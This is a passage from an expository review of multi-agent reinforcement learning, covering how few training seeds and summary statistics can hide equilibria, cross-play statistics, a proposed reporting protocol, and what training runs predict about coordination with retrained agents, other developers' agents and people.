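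There is also no direct test here of the prediction about the scale of random starting weights. If every adapter initially outputs zero, changing the scale of its random matrix does not change the initial policy, so the scale could affect the convention only through the updates.

The effect of the pretraining seed is also unknown. GPT-4o and Llama differ in data, architecture and fine-tuning as well as in their random starting weights, so their disagreement over "her" and "his" does not isolate the effect of the starting weights. Testing that effect would require running the naming game with each of several models pretrained identically except for the seed.

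## How papers report or hide differences between runs

Many of the deep-learning experiments described so far trained only four to ten groups of agents per setting. That is usually enough to notice an even split between two equilibria, but an equilibrium that few runs reach can easily fail to appear. Even when it does appear, the usual averages can hide it.

### What a few seeds miss

Suppose a share q of runs would end at a second equilibrium. The probability that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 20%, five seeds miss it with probability 0.33 and ten with probability 0.11. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, researchers need

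n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q),

which comes to 14 runs.

| Share of runs at the second equilibrium | Five seeds miss it | Ten seeds miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

The same calculation shows how weak the evidence is when only a few runs agree. If five stag hunt runs all end at hare, up to 45% of further runs could still end elsewhere, at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Ten identical outcomes lower the limit to 26%, and 30 lower it to 10%. The evidence is weaker if nobody specified the outcome in advance. If each run is equally likely to reach either of two conventions, five runs will all match one time in 16.

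A standard error does not account for outcomes that none of the runs reached. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, estimates it as s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of N runs, and the accompanying code multiplies this by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. If five runs earn identical returns, s is zero and the interval has zero width. The bootstrap, which resamples the five results with replacement, has the same problem because it cannot produce an outcome that was not among them. Even when the returns differ, a 95% interval from five runs needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96.

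*CRAX* (2026) is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the uncertainty interval was wider after 20 seeds than after three, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. Averaged over all eight tasks, the interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, so the paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. That may be fair for estimating a mean. But if one run in five reaches a particular equilibrium, going from five seeds to 14 raises the chance of seeing it from 67% to 96%.

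Comparing two training methods takes many more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, calculates how many seeds each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level. The standard formula is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. With σ at 5 percentage points, a 5-point improvement needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point improvement 44 and a 2-point improvement 99. The guide remarks that almost nobody runs a hundred.

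σ is large when runs split between two equilibria. In the stag hunt where runs end with a return of either 4 or 2, σ is 1 if half of them reach 4. A new method that raises the share of runs reaching the stag equilibrium from 50% to 60% raises the mean return by only 0.2, so the formula requires about 390 runs of each method.

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of seeds a test needs if paired runs tend to have the same outcome. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared a network with memory to one without it on a set of grid-world tasks, and recorded whether each run learned its task. A paired test there would need 93 seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs and 369 to detect a 5-point difference. But sharing a seed does not guarantee a useful pairing, because the same seed gives unrelated starting weights to networks of different sizes (*Random Scaling of Emergent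 Capabilities*, 2025).

More evaluation cannot replace more training runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, the variation in final success rates between seeds was real, so testing each trained policy for longer would not have reduced it. The study also used only 64 test maps, which limited conclusions about other maps more than the number of seeds did.

### Summaries that conceal an equilibrium

A mean can describe a result that almost no run produces. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Tosch and colleagues, 2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then tested every trained network on 100 games. For one algorithm on Q*bert, the mean score was 2,425 with a standard error of only 54, yet scores near 2,425 were among the rarest.

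Two groups of scores could mean that training runs settled on different strategies, but only if the difference is between networks. On Q*bert, Clary and colleagues found two groups within the scores of individual trained networks, so the same network did well in some games and badly in others. On Space Invaders, two groups appeared when they pooled the networks' scores.

A median can also mislead when runs either succeed or fail, because it follows the majority and jumps when the share of successes passes one half. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained models of many sizes with many seeds and found a similar effect in the most common accuracy, which jumped at a certain size. The mean rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually. The paper reports both the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the mean accuracy of those runs. For a stag hunt, the equivalent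 would be the share of runs that hunt stag, along with the return of those runs and the return of the rest.

The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarter of results and averages the rest. It became popular because it makes comparisons less sensitive to outlier runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing averages of five runs per game on an Atari benchmark gave false positives more than half the time. But in a game with several equilibria, trimming may discard a run that is an outlier because it reached a different equilibrium.

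If a share q of runs earns H and the rest earn L, the interquartile mean stays at L until q passes 25% and reaches H when q is 75%. In between, it is L + (H − L)(2q − ½), so it changes twice as fast as the ordinary mean as q grows. The next table shows this for a large set of stag hunt runs with returns of 4 and 2. The last column gives the chance that the best of ten runs hunts stag.

| Share of runs at stag | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median | Best of ten hunts stag |
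|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2 | 89% |
| 40% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2 | 99% |
| 60% | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4 | over 99% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 | over 99% |

When researchers pool scores from several tasks before trimming, whether a minority outcome in one task is kept depends on the scores in the others.

Reporting the best seed is misleading because it selects an equilibrium, as the last column shows. At a 20% share, the best of ten runs will nearly always hunt stag, although the method usually leads to hare. Clary and colleagues warn more generally that picking the highest score favours whatever is most variable. Choosing the best run is sensible for someone who wants to deploy that one policy, but its score is a poor guide to what another run would produce. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), an automated research system for aerospace control, first measures how much its baseline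 varies between seeds, then retrains promising candidates with new seeds and reports their mean instead of the best score.

For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends also reporting the average of the worst results. This average includes a rare bad equilibrium that an interquartile mean would leave out.

Self-play scores cannot distinguish equally good conventions, such as driving on the left or the right, even when a paper plots every score. Telling them apart requires a cross-play test or a record of what the agents do.

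### What audits have found

The main audit of multi-agent research is *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022), which examined 75 papers on cooperative deep multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. A third of them gave no proper estimate of uncertainty. Most used few independent training runs, and there was no common standard for how many to use. Many left out how often they evaluated the agents or over how many episodes.

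The audit also found that papers reported widely different win rates for QMIX, then the most popular method, on the same map of a StarCraft benchmark. Different game versions and training lengths explained some of this variation, but win rates still differed when both were the same.

The choice of tasks could also change a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's original data, which had five runs per algorithm on 14 maps. QMIX beat an older method, VDN, on the full set, but the advantage disappeared on a selection of six maps. Selections of that size and mix of difficulty are common in the literature.

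They proposed a standard protocol:

- ten training runs per algorithm
- 32 evaluation episodes after every 10,000 time steps
- a final test of 320 episodes with the best joint policy found during training
- interquartile means with bootstrap intervals for results across tasks
- public release of code and raw evaluation data

This would have been a clear improvement on common practice, and the raw data would let other researchers look for clusters. But the protocol is designed to rank algorithms in cooperative games and is less suited to studying equilibria. With ten runs, there is an 11% chance of missing an equilibrium that one run in five reaches. Even when that equilibrium appears, the interquartile mean can discard it. The protocol also includes no cross-play.

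No later audit appears to have repeated this count for multi-agent research. The closest is *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which checked 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models. It found evidence of repeated training in one of 15 papers on reasoning and in nine of 27 on agents, multi-agent systems or a mixture of topics. The other 32 papers, about three-quarters of the total, gave no indication of how much another training run might differ. The audit suggests that task maturity and computing costs may explain the difference between the two groups.

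Long training times make it hard to repeat experiments. In the study discussed next, one run of the slowest case took about 92 hours, so fourteen would take more than 50 days on a single machine.

### Falling returns in Coopetition-Gym

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments where agents have partly conflicting interests. They started with seven seeds and later extended the experiment to ten. In one environment, which models a platform company and the developers who depend on it, four algorithms' returns fell by 59% to 93% between the seven-seed baseline and the extension.

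Pant and Yu considered whether training had two possible outcomes. The pooled returns seemed to form a low cluster of roughly 2,500 to 3,400 and a high one of roughly 42,000 to 117,000, with nothing in between. If so, most of the first seven seeds had ended in the high cluster.

To check, they used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from having a single peak. The test uses a curve that plots, for each value, the share of results at or below it. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two clusters produce a flat stretch with a steep part on either side, which no single-peaked distribution can match. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the plotted curve and the closest single-peaked one. The p-value is the probability of a dip at least this large if there is only one peak.

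| Algorithm | Runs | Dip | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 16 | 0.142 | 0.0036 |
| MADDPG | 16 | 0.139 | 0.0050 |
| M3DDPG | 16 | 0.088 | 0.349 |

Pant and Yu conclude that the first two algorithms have two outcomes and describe the third as having one widely spread outcome. They list no result for the fourth, LOLA.

Their rule of running the test before making the claim is a good one. But the conclusion about M3DDPG goes too far, because failing to find two peaks does not show that there is only one. The test is also weak when one cluster is small. If both clusters are tight and the smaller contains a share s of the runs, the dip is s/2. A cluster of two runs out of 16 would give a dip of 0.0625, less than M3DDPG's 0.088, so the test could not detect it. A cluster with one-fifth of the runs gives a dip of 0.1, which is significant at the 5% level only with more than 20 runs.

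A more serious objection is that the two positive results may come from differences in reward rather than seed. To get 16 runs per algorithm, Pant and Yu pooled runs from three settings. An agent's reward is its own payoff in the first, its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs in the second, and the average payoff of all agents in the third. The same behaviour therefore earns a different return in each setting. If eight runs in one setting all earned about 3,000 and eight in another all earned about 80,000, the dip test would detect two clusters even though the seed made no difference.

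Adding partners' payoffs typically raised returns by only about 45% in this group of environments, far too little to explain clusters that are at least twelve times apart. But in the most extreme combination of algorithm and environment in the whole study, the added terms accounted for 97% of the return, making it more than thirty times higher. Different rewards might also lead agents to different equilibria, in which case the clusters would be real but caused by the reward. The three settings cannot have contributed equally to the pool, since 16 is not divisible by three.

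Pant and Yu describe the extension as three new seeds added to the original seven. If returns are never negative, adding three runs can lower the mean by at most 30%, even if all three earn nothing. The 59% to 93% drop in returns must therefore compare the old runs with the new ones, or reflect some other change between the two batches. Returns also fell for all four algorithms, as a difference between batches would predict.

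Training length is one possible explanation for the low cluster. In another environment, the study mixes runs of 600,000 and one million steps, and two of the same algorithms earned about 210,000 in the shorter runs and 643,000 in the longer ones. If the study also mixed run lengths here, the low cluster might consist of unfinished runs, though the gap would have to be much larger.

The clusters may still be genuine equilibria. One could check by listing each run's reward setting, training length and cluster, then repeating the test within a single setting. It would also help to correct for the search that led to these results, because the study covers more than 300 combinations of algorithm and environment, and some will look odd by chance.

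### Slow learning in Territory Paint Wars

*Territory Paint Wars*, in which two agents compete to control the most tiles on a grid, gives the opposite explanation. Its ten win rates against a random opponent ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The paper attributes this spread to slow learning in some runs.

Chance in the evaluation games explains less than a tenth of the variance, so the trained policies differed. The two weakest seeds scored 55.7% and 56.8%, well below the next at 74.7%. Ten runs are too few to tell whether this gap reflects a second outcome, and the dip statistic of about 0.09 is not unusual for a sample of that size.

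Slow learning is a plausible but untested explanation, and the evidence for it is also thin. The paper cites the two weak seeds' cumulative win rates in self-play, which were still rising. But a cumulative rate averages over all of training, so it can keep rising after the agent has stopped improving. Self-play results were also only moderately correlated with success against the random opponent (0.47 across the ten seeds).

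An earlier version of the agent got worse with more training, winning 73.5% of games against the random opponent after 8,000 episodes but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its self-play win rate stayed near 50% throughout because the two agents were changing together. The ten-seed version avoided this collapse by replacing the learning opponent with a random one in 20% of episodes. The 2022 protocol tests the best policy found during training, so the collapse would not have affected the earlier version's final score.

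The paper describes the collapsed pair as a Nash equilibrium of two over-specialized policies. If the payoff is winning, that can't be right. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy would win at least as often as it lost against any opponent, including a random one.

In the same paper, a single run can't show whether removing the reward for winning helps or hurts. One run without that reward reached 87.1%, which is 10 points above the ten-seed average of 77.1%. But that difference is less than one standard deviation, and the full method scored 93.9% with the same seed.

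### Cross-play pairs that share a run

In cross-play, the scores of pairs that share a run are not independent. Eight runs form 28 pairs, but each run appears in seven of them, so one unusually poor run lowers seven scores. Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual average over all pairs is correct in expectation, but the standard error that papers report with it wrongly treats the pairs as independent.

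The effect of treating pairs of runs as independent depends on why their scores differ. Suppose each pair's score is the overall average plus a contribution from each of its two runs, so that some runs are better partners than others. With S runs, the standard error is then too small by a factor of √(S − 1), or about 2.6 for eight runs.

Suppose instead that every run adopts one of two conventions, and that a pair scores 1 if its conventions match and 0 if they don't. If the conventions are equally common, knowing that run A matches run B doesn't help predict whether A matches C. The scores are then uncorrelated, and the usual standard error is correct. If 80% of runs use one convention, those runs match more partners than the rest do, so scores that share a run are correlated.

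Forkel and colleagues solve this by using each run once. For a two-player game, they train 2m runs and pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. This gives m independent scores. The estimate is their mean, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √m. A game with n players needs m × n runs.

For eight runs and an 80–20 split, the three options compare as follows. The true average score is 0.68.

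| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All 28 pairs, wrongly treated as independent | 0.09 |
| All 28 pairs, calculated correctly | 0.18 |
| Four separate pairs | 0.23 |

Using each run in only one pair gives a valid standard error but discards information, unless scores depend only on how good each run is. In that case, four separate pairs give exactly the same average as all 28. In this example, it would be better to average over all 28 pairs and estimate the uncertainty by leaving out one whole run at a time.

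Wolski and colleagues adopted the separate-pairs method, partly because they thought weak runs appear in too many pairings when every run is paired with every other. That worry seems misplaced, because random separate pairs include a weak run just as often on average. If three of eight runs are weak, for example, 18 of the 28 possible pairs (64%) include a weak run, and the expected share among random separate pairs is also 64%.

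### Exact repetition and reproducible findings

Repeating a run exactly is different from reproducing a finding. In *GzDRL* (2026), a set of tools for training simulated robots, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed gave learning curves that coincided, but the curves spread widely across five runs that differed only in seed.

For Coopetition-Gym, Pant and Yu ran one seed on two separate cloud machines, and the results matched to the last bit for all 267 combinations of algorithm, environment and reward they compared. In the same project, however, returns were up to 93% lower with new seeds.

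Repeating a run exactly helps researchers find bugs and re-examine strange runs. It may fail on a different computer, as it did for Nagarajan and colleagues. When it succeeds, it reproduces the same random choices, so it provides no new evidence about how often training reaches each equilibrium.

A finding about equilibria usually describes the share of runs that reach each one, such as "agents drive on the left in about half of the runs". To reproduce it, researchers need new seeds and preferably a new program. The split can vary from one set of runs to the next. If the true share is one half, there is about a 96% chance that agents will drive on the left in between 6 and 14 of 20 new runs.

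### A reporting protocol

A study that wants to show which equilibria training reaches could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the number of runs before training. Decide how rare an equilibrium may be before missing it is acceptable, then use the first table above: 14 runs for a share of 20%, or 29 for 10%. If that costs too much, run what is affordable and state the share that the sample could have missed.
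2. Keep the game, the reward, the training length and the software the same for every run. If one of them has to change, analyse the two batches separately.
3. Tune the method on one set of seeds and report results from another.
4. Test whether each run has finished. Train it for longer, then freeze all the agents but one and check whether that one can improve.
5. Write down a rule that assigns each run to an outcome by what the agents do, such as the side of the road they choose. Include a category for runs that failed or fit no known outcome, and count those runs too.
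6. Report the number of runs with each outcome, with a confidence interval. For 3 runs out of 10, the 95% interval stretches from about 7% to 65%.
7. Plot the return of every run as a separate point, and give means within each outcome as well as overall. Use the dip test only as a supplement, within one reward setting, and don't treat a high p-value as proof of a single outcome.
8. Publish the full cross-play table with runs grouped by outcome. Calculate its standard error from separate pairs or by leaving out whole runs.
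9. If one run is selected for deployment or demonstration, say how many it was chosen from, test it in new episodes, and give the share of runs that behaved the same way.
10. Release the individual scores, seeds and trained policies, so that others can pair them with their own agents.

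## What training runs can predict about deployed agents

Developers often train several groups of agents but deploy only one policy, usually in many copies. An average over runs describes the training method, and the chosen policy's score can be far from that average. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents scored far below the others in Hanabi cross-play. Developers can test the chosen policy directly to measure how it performs, but the next run of the same program may produce a different policy.

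How well the policy does also depends on whom it meets. The simple model of cross-play gives players a score of H if they share a convention and L if they don't. Suppose the deployed policy follows convention k, and a share gₖ of its partners follow it too. Its expected score is then

L + (H − L) gₖ.

The table applies this to four kinds of deployment.

| The policy meets | gₖ | What other seeds reveal about gₖ |
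|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 1 | Nothing, since it is already known |
| A retrained version | Share of new runs that reach k | A direct estimate |
| Agents from other developers | Share of those agents that follow k | An estimate, if the developers train in similar ways |
| People with their own conventions | Share of people who follow k | Little or nothing |

The evidence comes from simulations and from short experiments in which people played games. Applying it to agents in regular use is an inference.

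### Copies of one model

A policy's self-play score predicts how well its copies will do together, regardless of how other seeds did, but only if the test pairs policies the same way deployment will. If training produced a separate policy for each player, self-play pairs the first player's policy with the second's, so two copies of the first may never have played together. A cook that has learned to leave the dishes to its partner would also leave them to a copy of itself. Copies that keep learning after deployment can also diverge, and then they resemble separate training runs that started from the same weights.

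### A retrained version

Retraining from scratch with a new seed draws another run from the same distribution. The average cross-play score describes two random runs, but in this case one of them, the deployed policy, is already known. Suppose 80% of runs reach one convention and 20% reach another. Two random runs agree 68% of the time, but a retrained version agrees with the deployed policy 80% of the time if that policy follows the common convention and only 20% of the time if it follows the rare one. Developers can estimate how often retrained versions will agree with the deployed policy by pairing it with several new runs.

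Deploying the best of several training runs can make a retrained successor less similar to the deployed agent. If only 20% of stag hunt runs end at stag, the best of ten will usually hunt stag, but a single retrained run usually won't. Training ten new runs and again choosing the best makes the successor much more likely to match. This doesn't help with interchangeable conventions, because their self-play scores are the same.

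Old and new versions can clash only while both are in use. If a share m of the copies has been updated and copies meet at random, 2m(1 − m) of the meetings are between an old copy and a new one. This fraction peaks at one half, when half the copies have been updated. Replacing every copy at once avoids these meetings, but people or other agents may have adapted to the old version.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* reports a simulation similar to retraining, which started with a three-player Hanabi policy that imitated people and trained it further by self-play. When this training penalized departures from the original policy, the new policy stayed compatible with it. One imitator and two players trained with the penalty scored 18.92, while three imitators scored 7.19. A policy trained from the same starting weights without the penalty scored 3.99 with itself and 6.93 with players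 trained with the penalty.

This policy had lost most of its skill, so weak play could explain much of the result. The two-player comparison described earlier is better evidence of incompatibility, because the unpenalized policy did well with itself but poorly with the imitator. Starting from the old weights therefore does not guarantee compatibility. A penalty for departing from the old policy is a plausible remedy, and the NOMAD driving agents, which had one, agreed almost perfectly across seeds. None of these studies documents a deployed agent that stopped coordinating with others after an update, which would be stronger evidence of the problem.

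### Signs of the outcome early in training

Developers could save a lot of computation if they could tell early which convention a run will reach. In the two-lever game, the players' tilt towards lever A, x = p₁ + p₂ − 1, grows at a rate of x/2 near even play. Now add noise that would, by itself, give the tilt a standard deviation of σ after one unit of time. The lever that the players currently favour then wins with probability

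Φ(|x|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when there is no tilt, 84% when the tilt equals σ and 98% when it equals 2σ. Without further noise, the tilt takes only about 1.4 units of time to double, so an uncertain outcome can become nearly settled quite quickly.

There is little direct evidence on whether a neural network's behavior partway through training predicts its final convention. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, saved a checkpoint of each run when it reached half its final reward. They used these checkpoints as less skilled training partners and did not test their predictive value.

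One could test this by copying a partly trained group, continuing each copy with a different sampling seed, and recording how often the copies reach the same convention. The ratio (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀), introduced earlier for runs that share starting weights, would also work here and should rise towards 1 as training fixes the convention.

### Training with many different runs

If a policy will interact with agents it hasn't trained with, its developer can use the differences between runs to train it. For Fictitious Co-Play, Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 self-play agents for Overcooked that differed only in seed, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then froze these 96 policies and trained a new agent to do well with all of them.

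The new agent had to adapt to its partners within a game, because they never changed. The table shows how many soups the pair delivered per game, averaged over five kitchens, including results for a pool that contained only fully trained agents.

| Test partner | Full pool | Finished agents only | Finished agents with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
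| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Training with partners that differed only in their random seeds prepared agents poorly, even for playing with other self-play agents. Adding early versions of the same 32 partners helped more than varying their networks did. Some of this advantage arose because the full pool included untrained partners like those in the last row, but the gain was just as clear with the human imitator.

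In a trial with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play also made more deliveries than each of three alternatives: self-play, a population of 32 agents trained together, and an agent trained with a human imitator. Participants preferred it to all three. The participants and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

CoMeDi, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, does not rely on seeds to produce different conventions. It trains them one at a time, and each new policy πₙ maximizes

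J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π*) + β Jₘ(πₙ, π*),

where π* is the earlier convention most compatible with it. The first term rewards success in self-play, and the second penalizes success with the earlier convention. The third term, called mixed-play, discourages the sabotage of strangers described earlier. In mixed-play, a game starts with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves and then switches to self-play without notice. An agent that sabotages an unfamiliar situation therefore risks spoiling a game in which it is rewarded for success.

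In a small game where two players move along a beam, a player trained without mixed-play deliberately stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games. A moderate mixed-play weight (β = 0.5) stopped this and gave a perfect self-play score. With β = 1, the new policy followed exactly the same path as the first convention in 24% of games, so the method lost some of the variety it was meant to create.

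Sarkar and colleagues then trained one agent on eight CoMeDi conventions and tested it with 25 people in Overcooked's coordination ring. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play, 2.24 for a method that rewards agents for choosing different actions, and 2.08 for self-play. People scored 3.25 with an expert human partner.

A classifier matched play in these games to the eight conventions. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first, the ordinary self-play convention. Self-play therefore seems to have found the most common human convention, yet its agent did worst. A likely reason is that people departed from the convention in ways the agent had never seen. These conclusions are uncertain because the classifier could confidently place only 47% of the observations, and people may have been adapting to the CoMeDi agent.

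### Finding conventions in a cross-play table

Partners may also know several conventions, in which case following their first choice can be a mistake. ConventionPlay, published by Sriraman and colleagues in October 2026, trains an agent for this situation in four steps:

1. Train 30 or 40 self-play policies with different seeds and pair them all.
2. Group policies whose rows in the cross-play table are similar, meaning that they do well and badly with the same partners. Each group counts as a convention. The researchers set the number of groups from their knowledge of the game.
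3. Train adaptive partners that can each follow some of the conventions but not all.
4. Train the final agent with both the original policies and the adaptive partners.

The final agent learns to try a better convention first and switch to its partner's if the partner does not follow. In a 20-round matching game against a partner fixed on the worst convention, it held out for three to six rounds, while agents trained with most other methods switched within three.

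The next table compares it with Fictitious Co-Play in games where every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of the range of possible returns, and many partners cannot reach 100 because their policies don't include the best convention.

| Game | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
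|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Sharing tools to build an object | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay has a large advantage with adaptive partners, although an agent trained on CoMeDi conventions came close in the matching game, with a score of 48.1. Sriraman and colleagues report a performance loss of 0–5% with fixed partners. In one version of the tool game, however, it was seven points behind the best alternative. All the partners were simulated, and the researchers built some of the adaptive ones using the same procedure as for the training partners.

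They also found that seeds cover conventions unevenly. In a version of the matching game, four conventions gave the same reward but contained one, one, two and six compatible actions. Most seeds led to the one with six. When test partners were spread evenly over the four conventions, giving each discovered convention equal weight in training improved the return by up to 40%.

Equal weights suit that test, but Sarkar and colleagues' trial suggests that people may not be evenly spread across conventions. Reweighting also cannot add a convention that no seed reached.

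### Conventions missing from every seed

More seeds help only if training sometimes reaches the missing convention. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a convention that training never reached. In one Overcooked kitchen, cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every policy in the Fictitious Co-Play pool made only onion soup, because that earned more. The final agent, trained with this pool, put onions into pots that its partner had started filling with tomatoes.

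This agent scored 15.6 with a scripted partner that placed only tomatoes. Yu and colleagues proposed training some of the partners with randomly chosen hidden rewards, such as a bonus for handling tomatoes, and the resulting agent scored 277.9. The two methods scored about the same (343.7 and 340.3) with people who preferred onions, so testing only with those people would not have revealed the first agent's weakness with the tomato partner.

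Tests with imitators of human players can also fail to reveal it. In the coordination ring, the two methods scored almost the same with an imitator, at about 161 and 160. The researchers found that the imitators covered only a narrow part of how people play.

Sometimes training can reach every convention, but there are too many for a pool of seeds to cover. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four agents that each had to go to a different one of four destinations. If all 24 possible assignments were equally common, 32 seeds would miss about six on average. Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 in self-play but 236 in cross-play, where partners come from other runs. The researchers' method scored 957 in cross-play. It penalizes training partners for approaching certain states, which forces them to find other solutions.

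Agents trained with different seeds also share abilities that people lack. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft. The participants pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, compared with 6.12 for ordinary trained agents and 1.62 for agents with simulated reaction delays and limited perception. Training a partner with ordinary agents from more seeds would not have prepared it for such slow play.

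### Agents from other developers

If developers agree on a training method, pairing agents trained from different seeds may predict well how their agents will perform together, as Wolski and colleagues found for Other-Play in Yokai. Such tests also showed that pricing agents usually fail to keep prices high with new rivals. Developers who choose different methods or different language models cannot rely on these tests, as GPT-5.2's losses with other models' programs showed.

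Simmons and colleagues directly measured how agents perform with partners trained by an unfamiliar method. In their two-player version of the landing task, one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained ten agents with each of four methods and paired them with new partners produced by all four. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 280.1 with partners trained like those in their own pool and 232.6 with the rest. For agents trained with a population of other learners, the average fell from 277.9 to 242.9.

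Much of this drop came from the partners with human-like delays, which were the hardest for every agent, including those trained with such partners. Without these partners, the drops calculated from the published averages are about 22 and 10 points, so tests within one method still overestimated how well these agents would do with agents from other methods, but not by much.

### People with existing conventions

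Even when separate training runs agree on conventions, people may not share them, as Hu and colleagues' human trial showed in Hanabi. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) had already reported a similar problem in Overcooked, where agents trained without human data performed very well when paired with themselves but drastically worse when paired with a model that imitated human players.

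The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* offers a standard test for Hanabi. Its researchers collected 147,621 games from a website whose players use a shared set of conventions. They trained four policies to imitate these players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They then improved the policies by self-play, minimizing

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × departure from the imitator,

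with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The resulting human proxies chose the same action as the human player 63% of the time in two-player games.

Developers can train on 3,079 published games but cannot download the proxies. They register an agent in advance, and it plays 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. The table gives the first two-player scores, out of a maximum of 25.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
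|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth round | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitator of the published games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then penalized self-play | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation of the published games only | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-Belief Learning produced the best agent without using human data. This fits the earlier cross-play results, in which its separate runs agreed closely. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse, although its pool held 144 policies from 36 seeds. Other-Play had nearly the same mean score as Fictitious Co-Play but a higher median, which suggests that it usually played better but failed completely more often.

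Each row describes one selected agent, and another run might score differently. The researchers trained Fictitious Co-Play and ordinary self-play once each, and used the best of three runs for each of the three methods that used human data. They found little variation between seeds in how well agents predicted human moves, but agents that predict equally well might still coordinate differently. The proxies are also not human players, and the researchers call for direct tests with people.

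In two Overcooked studies, tests with artificial partners identified the method that worked best with people. Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play did best with both artificial and human partners. Kang and colleagues ran a trial with 40 people, using agents from five seeds per method, so their results depend less on one lucky run. Their method had the best cross-play score in the four kitchens where methods differed most, and the best results with people in all five. These findings support using cross-play to choose between methods, but not to predict how high the score with people will be.

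People also find it hard to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents built with human data did better with a varied group of players than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience did. The experts still did clearly better than the agents when playing with other experts, although the groups were small.

Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings hold with people. They plan a trial in which 100 participants will each play with agents from all four of their training methods. The trial will include ten separately trained agents per method, so it could also show how much success with people varies between training runs.
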